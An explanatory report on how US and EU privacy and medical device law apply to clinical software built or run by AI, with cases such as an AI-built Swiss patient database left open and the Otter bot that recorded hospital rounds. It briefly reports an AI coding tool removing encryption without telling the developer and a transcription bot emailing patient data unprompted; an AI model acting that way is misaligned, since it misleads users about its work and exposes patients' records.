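# Health privacy and medical device rules applied to clinical software written or run by AI

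## The three sets of rules and the two ways AI enters clinical software

Clinical software is software that people use to care for patients. It includes the record systems where doctors write notes, programs that check prescriptions for dangerous combinations, and phone apps that people with diabetes use to work out an insulin dose. Until a few years ago, professional developers wrote nearly all of it. Large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text that produce text or code on request, have changed who can write this software and what it can do. Clinicians who cannot program now build their own tools by describing them to an AI system. Companies also put LLMs inside their products to take notes, advise doctors and, in Utah, renew prescriptions.

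Much of the law on clinical software written or run by AI comes from three sets of rules, all drafted before LLMs could write a working program. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) is the main US federal law on the privacy of medical records. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software, under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. In the European Union, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the Medical Device Regulation (EU MDR), covers much the same products as the FDA's device rules. The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), works quite differently from HIPAA because it applies to almost anyone who handles personal data.

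### Software that AI writes and software that AI runs

A hypothetical clinic in Ohio has two doctors and several hundred patients who inject insulin. These patients must calculate a dose before each meal, and many get the arithmetic wrong. One of the doctors, who has never programmed, describes a dose calculator to a coding agent. An AI agent is an LLM with tools that let it carry out several steps without a person directing each one, and a coding agent uses its tools to write, run and correct code. Within an hour the clinic has a web app. The doctor tests a few calculations, finds them correct and texts the link to the patients. Building software by describing it to an AI system and using the code without reading it is called vibe coding.

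The calculator needs only a simple formula:

dose = (carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio) + ((glucose − target) ÷ correction factor) − insulin still active

Suppose a patient is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate and needs one unit of insulin for every 10 grams, or 6 units. The patient's blood glucose is 220 mg/dL, the target is 120, and each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50, so the correction adds 2 units. But 2 units from an earlier injection are still active, so the right dose is 6. If the coding agent's code didn't subtract those 2 units, the app shows 8. The 2 extra units would take glucose 100 points below target, to about 20 mg/dL, which is low enough to cause seizures or death.

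In this version, the LLM finishes its work before any patient opens the app. The app then does ordinary arithmetic on the phone, so the same numbers always give the same answer. The mistake is dangerous, but a tester who tries one patient with active insulin will find it, and a single correction removes it for everyone.

Patients dislike counting carbohydrates, so the doctor asks the agent to add a text box. The patient types "pasta and a small beer", the app sends the words to an LLM, and the LLM's estimate goes into the formula. The app now runs a model at every meal. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a discussion paper for one of the agency's advisory committees, calls this a "GenAI-enabled device", meaning a medical device in which generative AI is integral to the output or function. Such products may give different outputs for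 the same input, and they often rely on models that change quickly. A tester who enters "pasta" today therefore learns rather little about how the app will handle it next month. The models also hallucinate, generating false content that a user may take as real. The agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, so it is evidence of how the FDA framed the problem in 2024 but is not binding.

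The calculator with the text box is both AI-written and AI-operated. This combination is probably common, since anyone building with a coding agent can ask it to add a language model. No provision of HIPAA, the US device statute or the EU MDR depends on who or what wrote the code, and the clinic is responsible for the term the agent left out, just as it would be if a human contractor had left it out. But an LLM inside the product raises harder problems, because it makes what the product does difficult to define, and because patient data may go to another company each time the model runs.

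### HIPAA: who holds the information

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes the detailed HIPAA rules and enforces them through its Office for Civil Rights. HIPAA directly binds three groups, called covered entities. The eCFR, the government's continually updated online edition of federal regulations, lists them in *§ 160.102 Applicability*: health plans, clearinghouses (which convert billing data from one format to another), and health care providers who send health information electronically in connection with certain standard transactions.

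Health care providers are covered entities under HIPAA only if they send certain transactions electronically. HHS gives insurance claims, eligibility inquiries and referral requests as examples. Using email alone does not make a doctor a covered entity, but a provider who has a billing service send these transactions is still covered. A doctor who takes only cash and never sends such a transaction is outside HIPAA. The Ohio clinic bills insurers electronically, so it is a covered entity.

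HIPAA also binds business associates, the outside companies that handle patient information on a covered entity's behalf. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 160.103 Definitions* (2020) includes anyone outside the workforce who "creates, receives, maintains, or transmits" such information for a regulated function, as well as a business associate's own subcontractors. If the clinic's app stores glucose readings on a hosting company's servers, the hosting company is a business associate. So is the company that runs the LLM, if the text box sends it identifiable patient data. The clinic must have a written contract with each business associate it hires directly, and HHS can also hold business associates directly liable for some violations. Organisations that are neither covered entities nor business associates do not have to comply with HIPAA.

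The company behind the coding agent belongs in the chain if the doctor gives it information that HIPAA covers. A description of the formula, with made-up patients for testing, contains no such information. But a doctor who pastes in forty real patients' records to track down a bug is disclosing them to that company, and needs a contract with it before doing so.

Protected health information (PHI) is information about a person's health, care or payment for care that a covered entity or business associate holds, and that identifies the person or could reasonably be used to do so. A glucose reading next to a name is one example. The reading may stop being PHI if the identifiers are removed. HHS places no restrictions on de-identified data. It accepts data as de-identified if a qualified statistician formally determines that it is, or if a specified set of identifiers has been removed and the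 holder does not actually know of a way to identify people from what is left.

Three rules set out most of the duties. Under the Privacy Rule, a covered entity may use or disclose PHI only where the rule allows it or the patient authorises it in writing. Treatment, payment and running the organisation need no authorisation, so the clinic may feed a patient's readings into a calculator to treat that patient. The clinic would need the patient's written authorisation to sell the readings to an advertiser.

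The Security Rule covers PHI in electronic form. It requires an organisation to start with an accurate and thorough analysis of the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the data it holds. HHS's *Summary of the HIPAA Security Rule* lists safeguards that follow from this analysis: only authorised people may have access, and the system has to record activity for later review and verify that users are who they claim to be. Organisations may choose their own measures, and a two-doctor clinic may take its size and the cost into account. But the clinic has to consider a new evaluation when it adopts new technology. A doctor who texts out a link to an app that isn't in the clinic's risk analysis is very likely already in violation, even if no unauthorised person ever sees the data.

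HHS proposed a stricter and more specific Security Rule in January 2025, but the old one still applies. According to the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), a post by the trade group for makers of electronic record systems, the final rule is delayed until July 2027 or later, after HHS took it off its regulatory agenda. The proposed rule would require encryption to "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any, and the group argues that organisations would have to guess what compliance means. That criticism seems fair, and a doctor relying on a coding agent to get encryption right would have to guess more than most organisations.

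When safeguards fail, HHS's *Breach Notification Rule* treats an improper use or disclosure as a breach unless the organisation can demonstrate a low probability that the information was compromised. The assessment has to consider how sensitive and identifiable the data were, who received them, whether that person actually acquired or viewed them, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk. Suppose the agent left the clinic's database of 600 patients open to the internet. Unless the clinic can demonstrate that low probability, it has to notify every patient without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovery. Because the breach affects 500 or more people, the clinic also has to notify HHS on a similar timetable, and it has to notify the news media if more than 500 of the patients live in one state. If the clinic had encrypted the data in the way HHS specifies, it would not have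 to notify anyone.

These duties do not apply everywhere the data goes. Suppose a patient asks the clinic to send a year of glucose readings to a fitness app the patient has chosen. HHS advises that once an app outside HIPAA receives information at the patient's direction, the HIPAA rules no longer protect that information. The clinic generally may not refuse the request just because the app will share the readings or does not encrypt them. The same readings in the clinic's own calculator stay under HIPAA because the clinic provides that app. A patient who uses both apps may not realize that HIPAA covers the readings in only one of them.

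The reason is that Congress gave the department limited power. HHS (2002) said it had no authority over other private businesses, such as life insurers and employers. A company's role matters more than its line of business. According to HHS commentary reprinted in the law firm Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, a pharmacy benefit manager, which runs drug coverage for insurers, is a covered entity only to the extent that it meets one of the listed definitions, and is probably a business associate when it serves patients through a managed care network. Other laws apply to some companies outside the list. For example, the Federal Trade Commission enforces similar breach-notice duties against companies that offer personal health records.

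More data will soon cross this line because HHS has amended the Privacy Rule. It published the amendments on 19 November 2026, and *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, lists their effective date as 19 January 2027. According to *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026), the amendments shorten the deadline for giving patients their records from 30 days to 15 and make transfers to personal health apps free.

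### FDA device law: what the product is for

Whether the FDA's device rules apply depends first on the product. Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. It excludes articles that work mainly through chemical action or metabolism in the body, which are usually drugs. Software can be a device even without hardware of its own. Regulators call a program "software as a medical device" if it has its own medical purpose and is not part of a physical device. The clinic's calculator is a separate program on a patient's phone, unlike the code inside an insulin pump, which is part of the pump.

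In 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including billing and scheduling programs, wellness apps, and many electronic record systems. It also excluded clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a patient, if it meets four conditions. This last exclusion is for tools that health professionals use, so the Ohio calculator does not qualify because patients use it themselves.

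Whether software is a medical device then depends almost entirely on its intended use, the purpose its maker gives it. A spreadsheet that divides one number by another is not a device, but it probably becomes one if the result is headed "your insulin dose", even though the arithmetic is the same. FDA regulations define intended use as the objective intent of the people legally responsible for the labelling, and the agency can infer that intent from advertising, statements and the circumstances of distribution. A footer reading "for education only" would do little to show that an app is not a device if its only button is marked "calculate my dose".

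LLMs make this test harder to apply. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, usually from another company, on which a developer builds a clinical product. The FDA observes that companies do not generally intend foundation models as devices, but that developers who adapt them may produce something that meets the definition. The agency's example is a single foundation model behind two products, one that identifies tumour tissue in a biopsy image and another that chats about the image and the pathology report. If a product can respond to almost any request, its maker may have trouble showing where its intended use ends. The FDA concedes that it may then struggle to classify the product and decide which requirements apply. The calculator's text box has the same problem. It is there to estimate carbohydrates, but a patient can type "I feel shaky, should I skip the dose?" and the model may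 well answer.

A device's risk class determines how much its maker has to prove. Class I devices carry the least risk. Their makers follow general controls, such as registering with the FDA and reporting serious injuries, and most of these devices need no review before sale. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which can include performance testing. Most new Class II devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The two devices must have the same intended use, and the new one must use either the same technology or a different technology that raises no new kind of safety question.

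A new device with no existing device to serve as a comparison falls into class III by default, even if its risk is modest. Through the De Novo route, the maker can ask the FDA to place such a device in class I or II. If the agency agrees, makers of later products can cite it as their comparison. True class III devices, such as those that sustain life, need premarket approval, which requires the maker to provide valid scientific evidence, normally including clinical trials, that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective. The FDA has cleared insulin-dosing programs through 510(k), so a company that wanted to sell the Ohio calculator would probably take that route.

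The clinic may not have to register or file a 510(k). Section 510(g) of the statute exempts licensed practitioners from registration if they make devices solely for use in their own practice, and only those who must register have to file a 510(k). The FDA's policy on mobile medical apps applies the same idea to group practices: a doctor who makes an app can let colleagues in the practice give it to their patients without becoming a manufacturer. The calculator is still a device, but the FDA is unlikely ever to see it. The doctor loses the exemption by promoting it to other clinics. That limit made sense when a doctor's home-made device was a modified splint, but a doctor can cross it with a web app by forwarding one link.

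### The EU MDR: who has to check it

If the same clinic were in Lyon, the EU MDR would apply. Article 2 explicitly includes software in its definition of a medical device, and the medical purposes it lists include prediction and prognosis as well as diagnosis and treatment. A dose calculator for people with diabetes is a device under any reading of that definition. As in the United States, the manufacturer's stated purpose is central, and the evidence for it includes the label, instructions, sales material and clinical evaluation. General-purpose software does not become a device just because a hospital uses it.

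The regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk. Rule 11 sets the class for most medical software and puts software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or higher. In class I, the manufacturer generally assesses its own product, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, which permits sale throughout the EU. However, class I devices that are sterile, measure something or are reusable surgical instruments need some outside review. From class IIa upwards, the manufacturer needs a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines technical documentation, and the manufacturer cannot apply the CE mark until it has the resulting certificate.

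In the EU, no government agency clears the product, which is the largest difference from the American system. Another difference is that even the manufacturer of a class I device, whom nobody inspects before sale, must hold technical documentation and a clinical evaluation and monitor the device once it is in use. The EU AI Act adds duties for some products that contain AI.

Europe's exemption for home-made devices is narrower. Article 5(5) lets a health institution make and use a device in-house if the device meets the regulation's safety requirements and the institution has a suitable quality system and does not pass the device to another legal entity. The institution must also justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs. The doctor in Lyon would struggle to meet that condition because insulin-dose calculators with a CE mark already exist. An app that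 patients use at home also fits poorly under a rule about devices used within institutions.

### Passing one law and failing another

Suppose the Ohio clinic handles privacy well. It does a risk analysis, encrypts the readings, limits access, keeps logs and signs a contract with the hosting company. The app still shows 8 units where the patient needs 6, because the coding agent left out the term for active insulin. HIPAA does not require doses to be correct. The Security Rule does protect the "integrity" of data, but HHS defines that as freedom from unauthorised alteration or destruction. The app calculated the wrong dose, but it stored that number unaltered and showed it only to the right patient.

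The reverse is also possible. Suppose a company takes over the calculator, corrects the formula, tests it and obtains 510(k) clearance. A second clinic starts using it and sends the company its patients' names and readings without signing a business associate contract. The doses are right, but the clinic has violated HIPAA from the first day. The regimes overlap a little on security, because since 2023 the device statute has required makers of internet-connected devices to submit a plan for dealing with security flaws. But FDA reviewers look at security because a compromised device can hurt someone. They do not check whether each customer has signed the required contracts, and a patient could not learn from the clearance who else receives the readings.

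The text box also creates a difficulty after launch, because the product's behaviour may change if the model company replaces its model, even if neither the clinic nor the calculator's maker has changed the code. HIPAA may require little in response, provided the data still go to the same company under the same contract. Device law requires the maker to work out whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, in which case it needs a new 510(k). The maker can do this only if it learns of the change.

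Some clinical software falls outside both HIPAA and the FDA's device rules. If a doctor takes only cash, sends no electronic claims, and gives a vibe-coded dose calculator to the practice's own patients, HIPAA does not bind the doctor and the FDA requires neither registration nor clearance. If the calculator shows a wrong dose and a patient dies, the family can sue for malpractice and the state medical board can open a case, but no federal health regulator would have had reason to look at the app beforehand.

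## A medical practice writes its own patient record system with a coding agent

In March 2026 a patient in Switzerland described a medical practice that had used a coding agent to write its own patient management system instead of buying an established one (Brunner, 2026, *An AI Vibe Coding Horror Story*). Someone at the practice had told the patient about watching a video on how easily anyone can now make software with AI. The practice had imported its patient records into the system, which also sent audio of appointments to two AI services. The patient looked into the system and within thirty minutes had read and write access to everything in it.

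The only source for this case is Brunner's post, dated 28 March. Brunner does not name the practice, so outsiders cannot check the story. It is believable mainly because the fault is common and a commercial product had the same one a year earlier.

### Checks in the browser and checks in the database

In a conventional web application, the browser sends each request to a server that the organisation controls. The server checks who is asking, fetches only what that person may see from the database and sends it back. Coding agents and app builders often avoid building a server by putting the application's code in the browser and connecting it directly to a hosted database.

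The shorter route can be safe, but only if the database checks whether each request is allowed. Code in the browser runs on the visitor's own computer, where the visitor can read it, change it or ignore it. If that code says to show the patient list only to staff who have signed in, it controls what appears on the screen but not what the database will send to someone who queries it directly.

An outsider needs very little skill to bypass the page and query the database directly. The page's code, which every visitor's browser receives, contains the database's web address and a key. The key isn't secret, because it identifies the application and not the person using it. The outsider copies the address and the key, then sends the database a one-line request for every row in the table of patients. If the database has no rules of its own about who may see which row, it returns them all. A similar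 request could change a row, for example by deleting the record of a patient's penicillin allergy.

Row-level security is the feature that prevents this. The builder switches it on for a table and attaches a policy, which is a condition that the database tests for each row before returning it. Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757*, a security company's guide to the fault, gives a typical condition. It compares the user number stored in the row with the number of the person who has signed in:

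user_id = auth.uid()

Under this policy, a patient who requests the whole table gets only their own rows, and someone who has not signed in gets nothing. Staff need a different condition. A receptionist, for example, has to see the appointment list but probably shouldn't see psychotherapy notes.

In Brunner's account, the practice's database had no row-level security and the access checks ran only in the browser. Nobody would notice this in normal use, because staff who sign in see the right patients whether or not the database restricts access. The flaw has no visible effect until an outsider sends a request that the system's own pages never send. That makes it harder to catch than the missing insulin term in the Ohio clinic's calculator, which a tester can spot because the app displays a wrong number.

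The builder could ask the coding agent whether the system is secure, but the answer may not be reliable. In *Bad Vibes*, a test by the campaign group Privacy International, an experienced developer used AI tools to build an app for logging medications, blood pressure and anxiety scores. The login worked, but the code stored passwords without a salt, the random data that makes identical passwords look different in the database. It also gave administrators access to users' aggregated data by default. When the developer complained about faulty encryption in a separate messaging project, the tool removed the encryption without telling them. A novice who built a simpler website got explanations that were either vague or full of jargon. The group tried only four projects, and newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes. The novice's problem is harder to fix, because a person who can't read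 code can't tell a correct assurance from a false one.

### The same fault in a commercial product

Lovable is a service that writes apps from customers' descriptions. In March 2025 the developer Matt Palmer found that apps made with Lovable often lacked secure row-level policies. His *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025) traces the fault to the apps' design, in which the app runs mostly in the browser and relies on outside services for login and storage. His technical description, *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), adds that the policies in some projects did not match what the app was supposed to allow. Switching on row-level security is therefore not enough, since a policy can exist and still let in the wrong people.

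Superblocks, which sells a competing way to build apps, says more than 170 apps were exposed. Its *Lovable Vulnerability Explained* reports that testers retrieved email addresses, phone numbers, payment status and keys to other services, and that outsiders could override the payment settings of one live app.

The fault is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, describes a flaw in Lovable up to 15 April 2025 that let outsiders who had not signed in read or write any database table of the sites it generated. *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity as critical, at 9.3 out of 10. The entry is labelled "disputed". According to NIST's record, Lovable objects that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own application.

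That objection is about responsibility, and a clinic would find it hard to answer. Under HIPAA, a covered entity is responsible for who can open its records, whatever tool it used to build the system. But many people use an app builder because they couldn't write an access policy themselves, and they are unlikely to know that they are responsible for one.

### Brunner's practice under HIPAA

Brunner cites the revised Swiss Federal Act on Data Protection (nDSG), which requires security appropriate to the risk. Swiss criminal law separately punishes doctors who reveal patients' secrets. HIPAA does not apply in Switzerland, but the facts of this case make a good test of it. If the practice were American and billed insurers electronically, it would be a covered entity under HIPAA.

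HHS would first ask for the risk analysis. A small practice can write a short one, but it has to cover everywhere the practice keeps electronic PHI. An analysis that missed a patient database open to the internet could hardly be accurate and thorough. One that the practice wrote for its old record system and never updated wouldn't help much either.

The access control violation is the clearest, because a login page that an outsider can skip does not limit the records to authorised people. The missing control would be a violation even if nobody but Brunner had ever got in.

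The practice would probably also fall short on activity records, which the rule calls audit controls. A hosted database may well log requests automatically, but all outsiders who use the public key look the same in the log, and staff who don't know the log exists will not examine it.

Poor logs make the breach problem worse because the practice has to show that a compromise was improbable. It might be able to show that for Brunner's visit, since it knows who looked and could ask for written assurance that Brunner kept no copies. But without a usable log, it probably cannot show it for anyone else who might have found the database since it went online, and would have to notify every patient. The 60-day limit starts when the practice learns of the breach, or would have learned of it with reasonable diligence.

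The appointment audio involves a separate violation. A recording of an identifiable patient describing symptoms to a clinician is PHI, so the practice would need a business associate contract with both AI services before sending any audio. Without those contracts, every recording it sent would be an improper disclosure, even if the database were secure and the AI companies deleted the audio within seconds. Hospitals that buy AI note-takers from specialist vendors need the same contracts.

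Vibe coding also changes whom HHS can hold liable. When a practice hires a company to build and run its records, that company is a business associate, and HHS can penalise it directly, as it did another business associate, MMG. According to *OCR announces 11th and 12th Risk Analysis Initiative enforcement actions*, a summary by the law firm McDonald Hopkins, MMG disclosed PHI improperly, did no adequate risk analysis and failed to tell the covered entities about a breach. The company behind a coding agent has no such duties if the practice builds with made-up patients and imports the real records itself. The practice is then the only party HHS can hold liable for the missing policy.

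### Red Access finds thousands of exposed apps

The best evidence that the Swiss practice isn't an isolated case comes from Red Access, an Israeli security company that was studying employees' unauthorised use of AI tools ("shadow AI") for its customers. In May 2026 it reported finding about 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other web assets that people had made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify.

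These companies let customers host apps on the companies' own web domains. Red Access found exposed apps by searching Google and Bing for those domains together with other terms and opening the results. In many of the exposed apps, anyone with the address could see the data. Others asked visitors to sign in but accepted any email address. Some gave visitors administrative privileges, including the power to remove other administrators.

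Most reports repeat the figure 5,000, but the two outlets that broke the story described it differently. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reported about 5,000 assets "containing sensitive corporate data". WIRED, as quoted in Slashdot's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data*, reported more than 5,000 apps with virtually no security, of which around 40%, close to 2,000, seemed to reveal private data.

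Red Access itself wrote in an article for The Hacker News (2026) that roughly 5,000 of the 380,000 assets looked corporate and that more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data without basic access controls. TechTarget also describes 5,000 corporate apps and puts the sensitive share at 40%. Axios appears to have merged the corporate apps with the subset that exposed sensitive data. The sources still differ slightly on whether that subset was just under or just over 2,000.

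Several of the examples come from health care. Axios lists a hospital app containing summaries of doctor-patient conversations, patient complaints and staff schedules. Another app exposed conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children. Red Access showed WIRED what appeared to be a hospital's work assignments, with doctors' personal details. If these organisations were American covered entities, the conversation summaries would be PHI and the hospital would have to assess the breach. The work assignments would not be PHI if they identified only doctors.

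Red Access sells a product for detecting such apps, so it has an interest in alarming people. But Axios independently verified several exposed apps, including one with details of a health company's active clinical trials in the UK, and WIRED confirmed that some of those it saw were still online. The scan cannot show how common the problem is in medicine. It covered only four companies' domains and pages that search engines had indexed, and Red Access published no count for health care. The scan would probably miss a practice that moved its app to its own web address.

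The platforms objected to the findings and to how Red Access had handled them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said users choose whether an app is public and can change the setting with one click. He complained that Red Access gave the company no more than 24 hours before going to the press. Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data* (2026) adds that Masad pointed to two security products Replit had released in recent weeks. A Base44 spokesperson said that Red Access had deliberately withheld the apps' addresses and that the owners of two apps had made them public on purpose. Lovable said the report it received lacked the addresses and technical details needed to investigate, but that it was looking into some of the listed cases. Netlify did not respond to Axios.

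The complaint about missing addresses is reasonable, because a platform can't warn a hospital it can't identify. The argument about settings is weaker. Axios reports that some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed the setting, which is a poor default for customers who may not know the setting exists. It also makes little difference under HIPAA whether the platform worked as designed, because a hospital that put patient conversations in a public app has still disclosed PHI.

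Hospitals may also struggle to find these apps on their own. Red Access argues that ordinary security software classifies building an app as normal web browsing, and tends to treat thousands of different apps on one platform as a single approved service. The argument supports the company's sales pitch, but it is plausible, and its first recommendation, asking employees what they have built, is free. A hospital that doesn't ask will leave those apps out of its risk analysis.

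### How HHS finds violations and what it penalises

HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) mostly learns of possible violations from complaints by patients and employees and from organisations that report their own breaches. It also opens compliance reviews on its own initiative, usually after a large breach report. In its 2024 report to Congress, HHS counted 30,256 new complaints and 730 new compliance reviews. It resolved 28,228 complaints that year, and nine of those cases, or about one in 3,100, ended in a settlement payment or civil penalty, for a total of $1,180,781.

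Most payments come through a resolution agreement, a settlement in which the organisation accepts obligations that often include a plan to correct its security. The HIPAA Journal's *What are the Penalties for HIPAA Violations?* lists minimum formal penalties of $100 per violation for the least blameworthy conduct and $50,000 for the worst, before adjustment for inflation. OCR considers how long the violation lasted, how many people it affected, what harm it did and what the organisation can afford. State attorneys general can also bring their own cases.

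In nearly all the security cases of 2025 and 2026, a criminal got into an organisation's systems, the organisation reported the breach, and OCR found that it had never done a proper risk analysis. OCR has made this failure a formal enforcement priority, and in February 2026 it settled with Top of the World Ranch Treatment Center, an addiction clinic in Illinois. HHS called the settlement the 11th action of its Risk Analysis Initiative. Physicians Practice (2026) reports that a phishing attack in 2023 compromised the records of 1,980 patients and that the clinic paid $103,000. That is about $52 per patient, which is probably the best available guide to what a small practice could expect to pay if its home-made system leaked patient records.

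The larger cases mostly involve ransomware, malicious software that blocks access to data until the victim pays. In April 2026 HHS announced four ransomware settlements at once, over breaches affecting more than 427,000 people. The HIPAA Journal's *OCR Fines Four Regulated Entities for HIPAA Violations* puts the total paid at $1,165,000. OSF Healthcare paid $552,250 over another ransomware breach (Jaeger, 2026, *OSF Healthcare pays $552,250 for HIPAA violations from ransomware breach*). By the end of July HHS had counted 21 ransomware actions. OCR's other main priority is patients' access to their own records, and in August HHS announced its 55th action over such access, against Azul Vision.

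It is less clear whether enforcement is growing or shrinking. The HIPAA Journal counts 13 penalties in 2023, 16 in 2024 and 21 in 2025. But in an August post, *Record Access Remains an Issue*, the health lawyer Fisher (2026) says the pace of settlements had slowed significantly over the previous year and a half. Both could be right if OCR announced many of the 2025 cases early that year. HHS announced at least ten settlements between February and October 2026, which would fit a slowdown if there were few others.

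No public OCR action over AI-written software was known as of early December 2026. That absence is hard to interpret, partly because OCR's settlements seldom contain much detail, as *Ransomware Fallout* (Fisher, 2026) notes about a case against Lehigh Valley Health Network. A case could therefore involve vibe-coded software without the public knowing. OCR is also slow. It announced the Lehigh Valley settlement on 29 October 2026, more than three and a half years after the attack in February 2023. At that speed, a case over a database that an American practice left open in March 2026 would end in late 2029.

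OCR wouldn't need a new legal theory to bring such a case, because a practice that builds its record system with a coding agent and does no risk analysis commits the same violation as the addiction clinic in Illinois. But OCR would have difficulty finding out about it. Ransomware stops a hospital from working, so the hospital knows within hours and has to report the breach. When someone copies an open database, the system keeps running normally and the practice may not notice. OCR would then have to rely on a complaint from a patient or employee who, like Brunner, has both the skill to notice the fault and a reason to look, and very few patients have both.

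### The delayed update to the Security Rule

HHS wanted to make the Security Rule more demanding well before these cases. It had made few changes to the rule since 2003, apart from those in 2013. HHS proposed an update in January 2025, citing the sharp rise in cyberattacks, the modernisation of health care technology and the need for clearer requirements.

The proposal would replace much of the current flexibility with specific duties. Organisations would have to encrypt electronic PHI and use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. They would have to divide their networks so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest, and audit their compliance every year. They would also have to keep a written inventory of technology that handles PHI, scan for vulnerabilities at least every six months, and run a penetration test, in which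 a specialist tries to break in, at least once a year.

The proposal drew more than 4,700 comments. EHR Association's *The Security Snooze Button* (2026) summarises the main objections, many of which the association shares. Commenters singled out HHS's estimate that the annual audit would take two hours. The association calculated that complying with the whole proposal would take a single maker of record systems more than 12,700 hours, which HHS had not counted. The association's members would have to do that work, so its figure is not neutral, but HHS's two-hour estimate is hard to believe. Commenters also wanted lighter duties for small organisations, some of which have no security staff. Most of the new duties would apply 180 days after the rule took effect, and the association asked for at least 18 months from publication for the hardest ones.

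The EHR Association also objects to vague standards. Besides the encryption wording, it criticises a requirement for unique passwords that follow "current authoritative source recommendations", because the proposal does not identify the source.

HHS had planned to issue the final rule in May 2026 but moved the date to July 2027. The law firm DWT reports that HHS reclassified the project from "final rule stage" to "long term actions" at the same time, and stresses that such dates are only projections. The law firm Alston & Bird still thinks HHS will probably finalise the rule in some form (*HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027*, 2026). DWT expects only some of the proposals to survive, most likely the less controversial ones.

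Several of the proposed requirements would have done little for a practice like Brunner's. A database with encrypted files still decrypts rows for any request it accepts, and multi-factor authentication protects a login page that the outsider doesn't need to use. A penetration test would very probably have found the open database on the first day. But HHS may drop the testing requirement and keep encryption and multi-factor authentication, which have broad support in principle, even among critics who find the requirements too rigid. Even if HHS keeps the testing requirement, a practice that ignores the current rule might not commission a test.

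HHS may also miss the new date. The separate Privacy Rule amendments of November 2026 took almost six years from proposal to final rule (Alder, 2026, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*). If the Security Rule takes as long, HHS will finish it in December 2030.

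## AI note-takers and agents that handle hospital records

The Swiss practice in Brunner's account sent audio of its appointments to two AI services. Hospitals do the same on a much larger scale with commercial note-takers, which record a conversation, transcribe it and have an LLM draft the clinical note. Some vendors also sell agents that look things up in hospital systems and act on what they find. Three incidents in 2024 and 2025 involved such companies. A transcription bot joined a clinical meeting in Ontario, a health system in San Diego allegedly recorded patients without asking them, and a seller of AI agents left a hospital database in Buffalo open to the internet.

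### A bot joins a meeting in Ontario

On 23 September 2024, doctors at an Ontario hospital met online for hepatology rounds, where they discuss patients with liver disease. A transcription tool called Otter.ai joined the call and recorded it without notice. It then emailed 65 people a summary and access to the transcript. The transcript included the names, diagnoses and treatment of seven patients who were in the hospital at the time.

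An AI transcription bot joined a hospital meeting through the calendar of a doctor who had left the hospital in June 2023, according to *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario. The doctor had joined the meeting group with a personal email address, against hospital policy, and the organiser never removed it. In September 2024, fifteen months after leaving, the doctor installed the transcription tool, Otter, on a personal device. Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* explains that Otter can scan a user's calendar, join meetings and share the results with other participants without the user directly intervening.

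The hospital learned of the recording because the bot emailed it to the participants. The hospital cancelled the bot's invitation and told everyone on the list to delete the email. Fifty-three people confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it, and the other 12 had apparently left the hospital. The hospital also told the former doctor to ask Otter to delete the recording, but the doctor never replied. On 17 December the hospital reported the breach to the commissioner and wrote to five of the seven patients, as the other two had died.

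Ontario's Personal Health Information Protection Act applied, and the commissioner's office replied in October 2025 with recommendations and no fine. It told the hospital to ask Otter directly for deletion, and to check that departing staff lose their calendar invitations along with their other access. It also recommended a virtual lobby, where the host must admit each participant manually. That would probably have stopped the bot if the host had checked the names. The hospital's own technical fix was a firewall that blocks people on site from using tools like Otter, but it would not have stopped a bot that joined from outside with a valid link.

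An American hospital would have had a similar problem under HIPAA. Patient information went to a company with no business associate contract, so the hospital had no contractual right to have it deleted. The letters to patients, sent 85 days after the meeting, would also have missed HIPAA's 60-day deadline. But HHS might have paid little attention, because hospitals report breaches affecting fewer than 500 people only once a year.

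### Recording patients in San Diego

In April 2025 Abridge (2025) announced that Sharp HealthCare, the largest integrated health system in San Diego, was introducing Abridge's note-taking software across the organisation. Jose Saucedo had an appointment at a Sharp clinic that July and later read the notes. According to the notes, Saucedo had been told that the appointment was being recorded and had consented, which Saucedo denies.

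Saucedo sued in late November in San Diego Superior Court and seeks to represent other patients. Saucedo alleges that Abridge captured everything in the exam room and sent the audio to its servers, where employees could review it (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). According to the complaint, Sharp apologised and acknowledged the recording when Saucedo complained, but said the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month. Saucedo estimates in the complaint that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. Sharp told reporters that it could not comment on pending litigation, according to ArcaMax.

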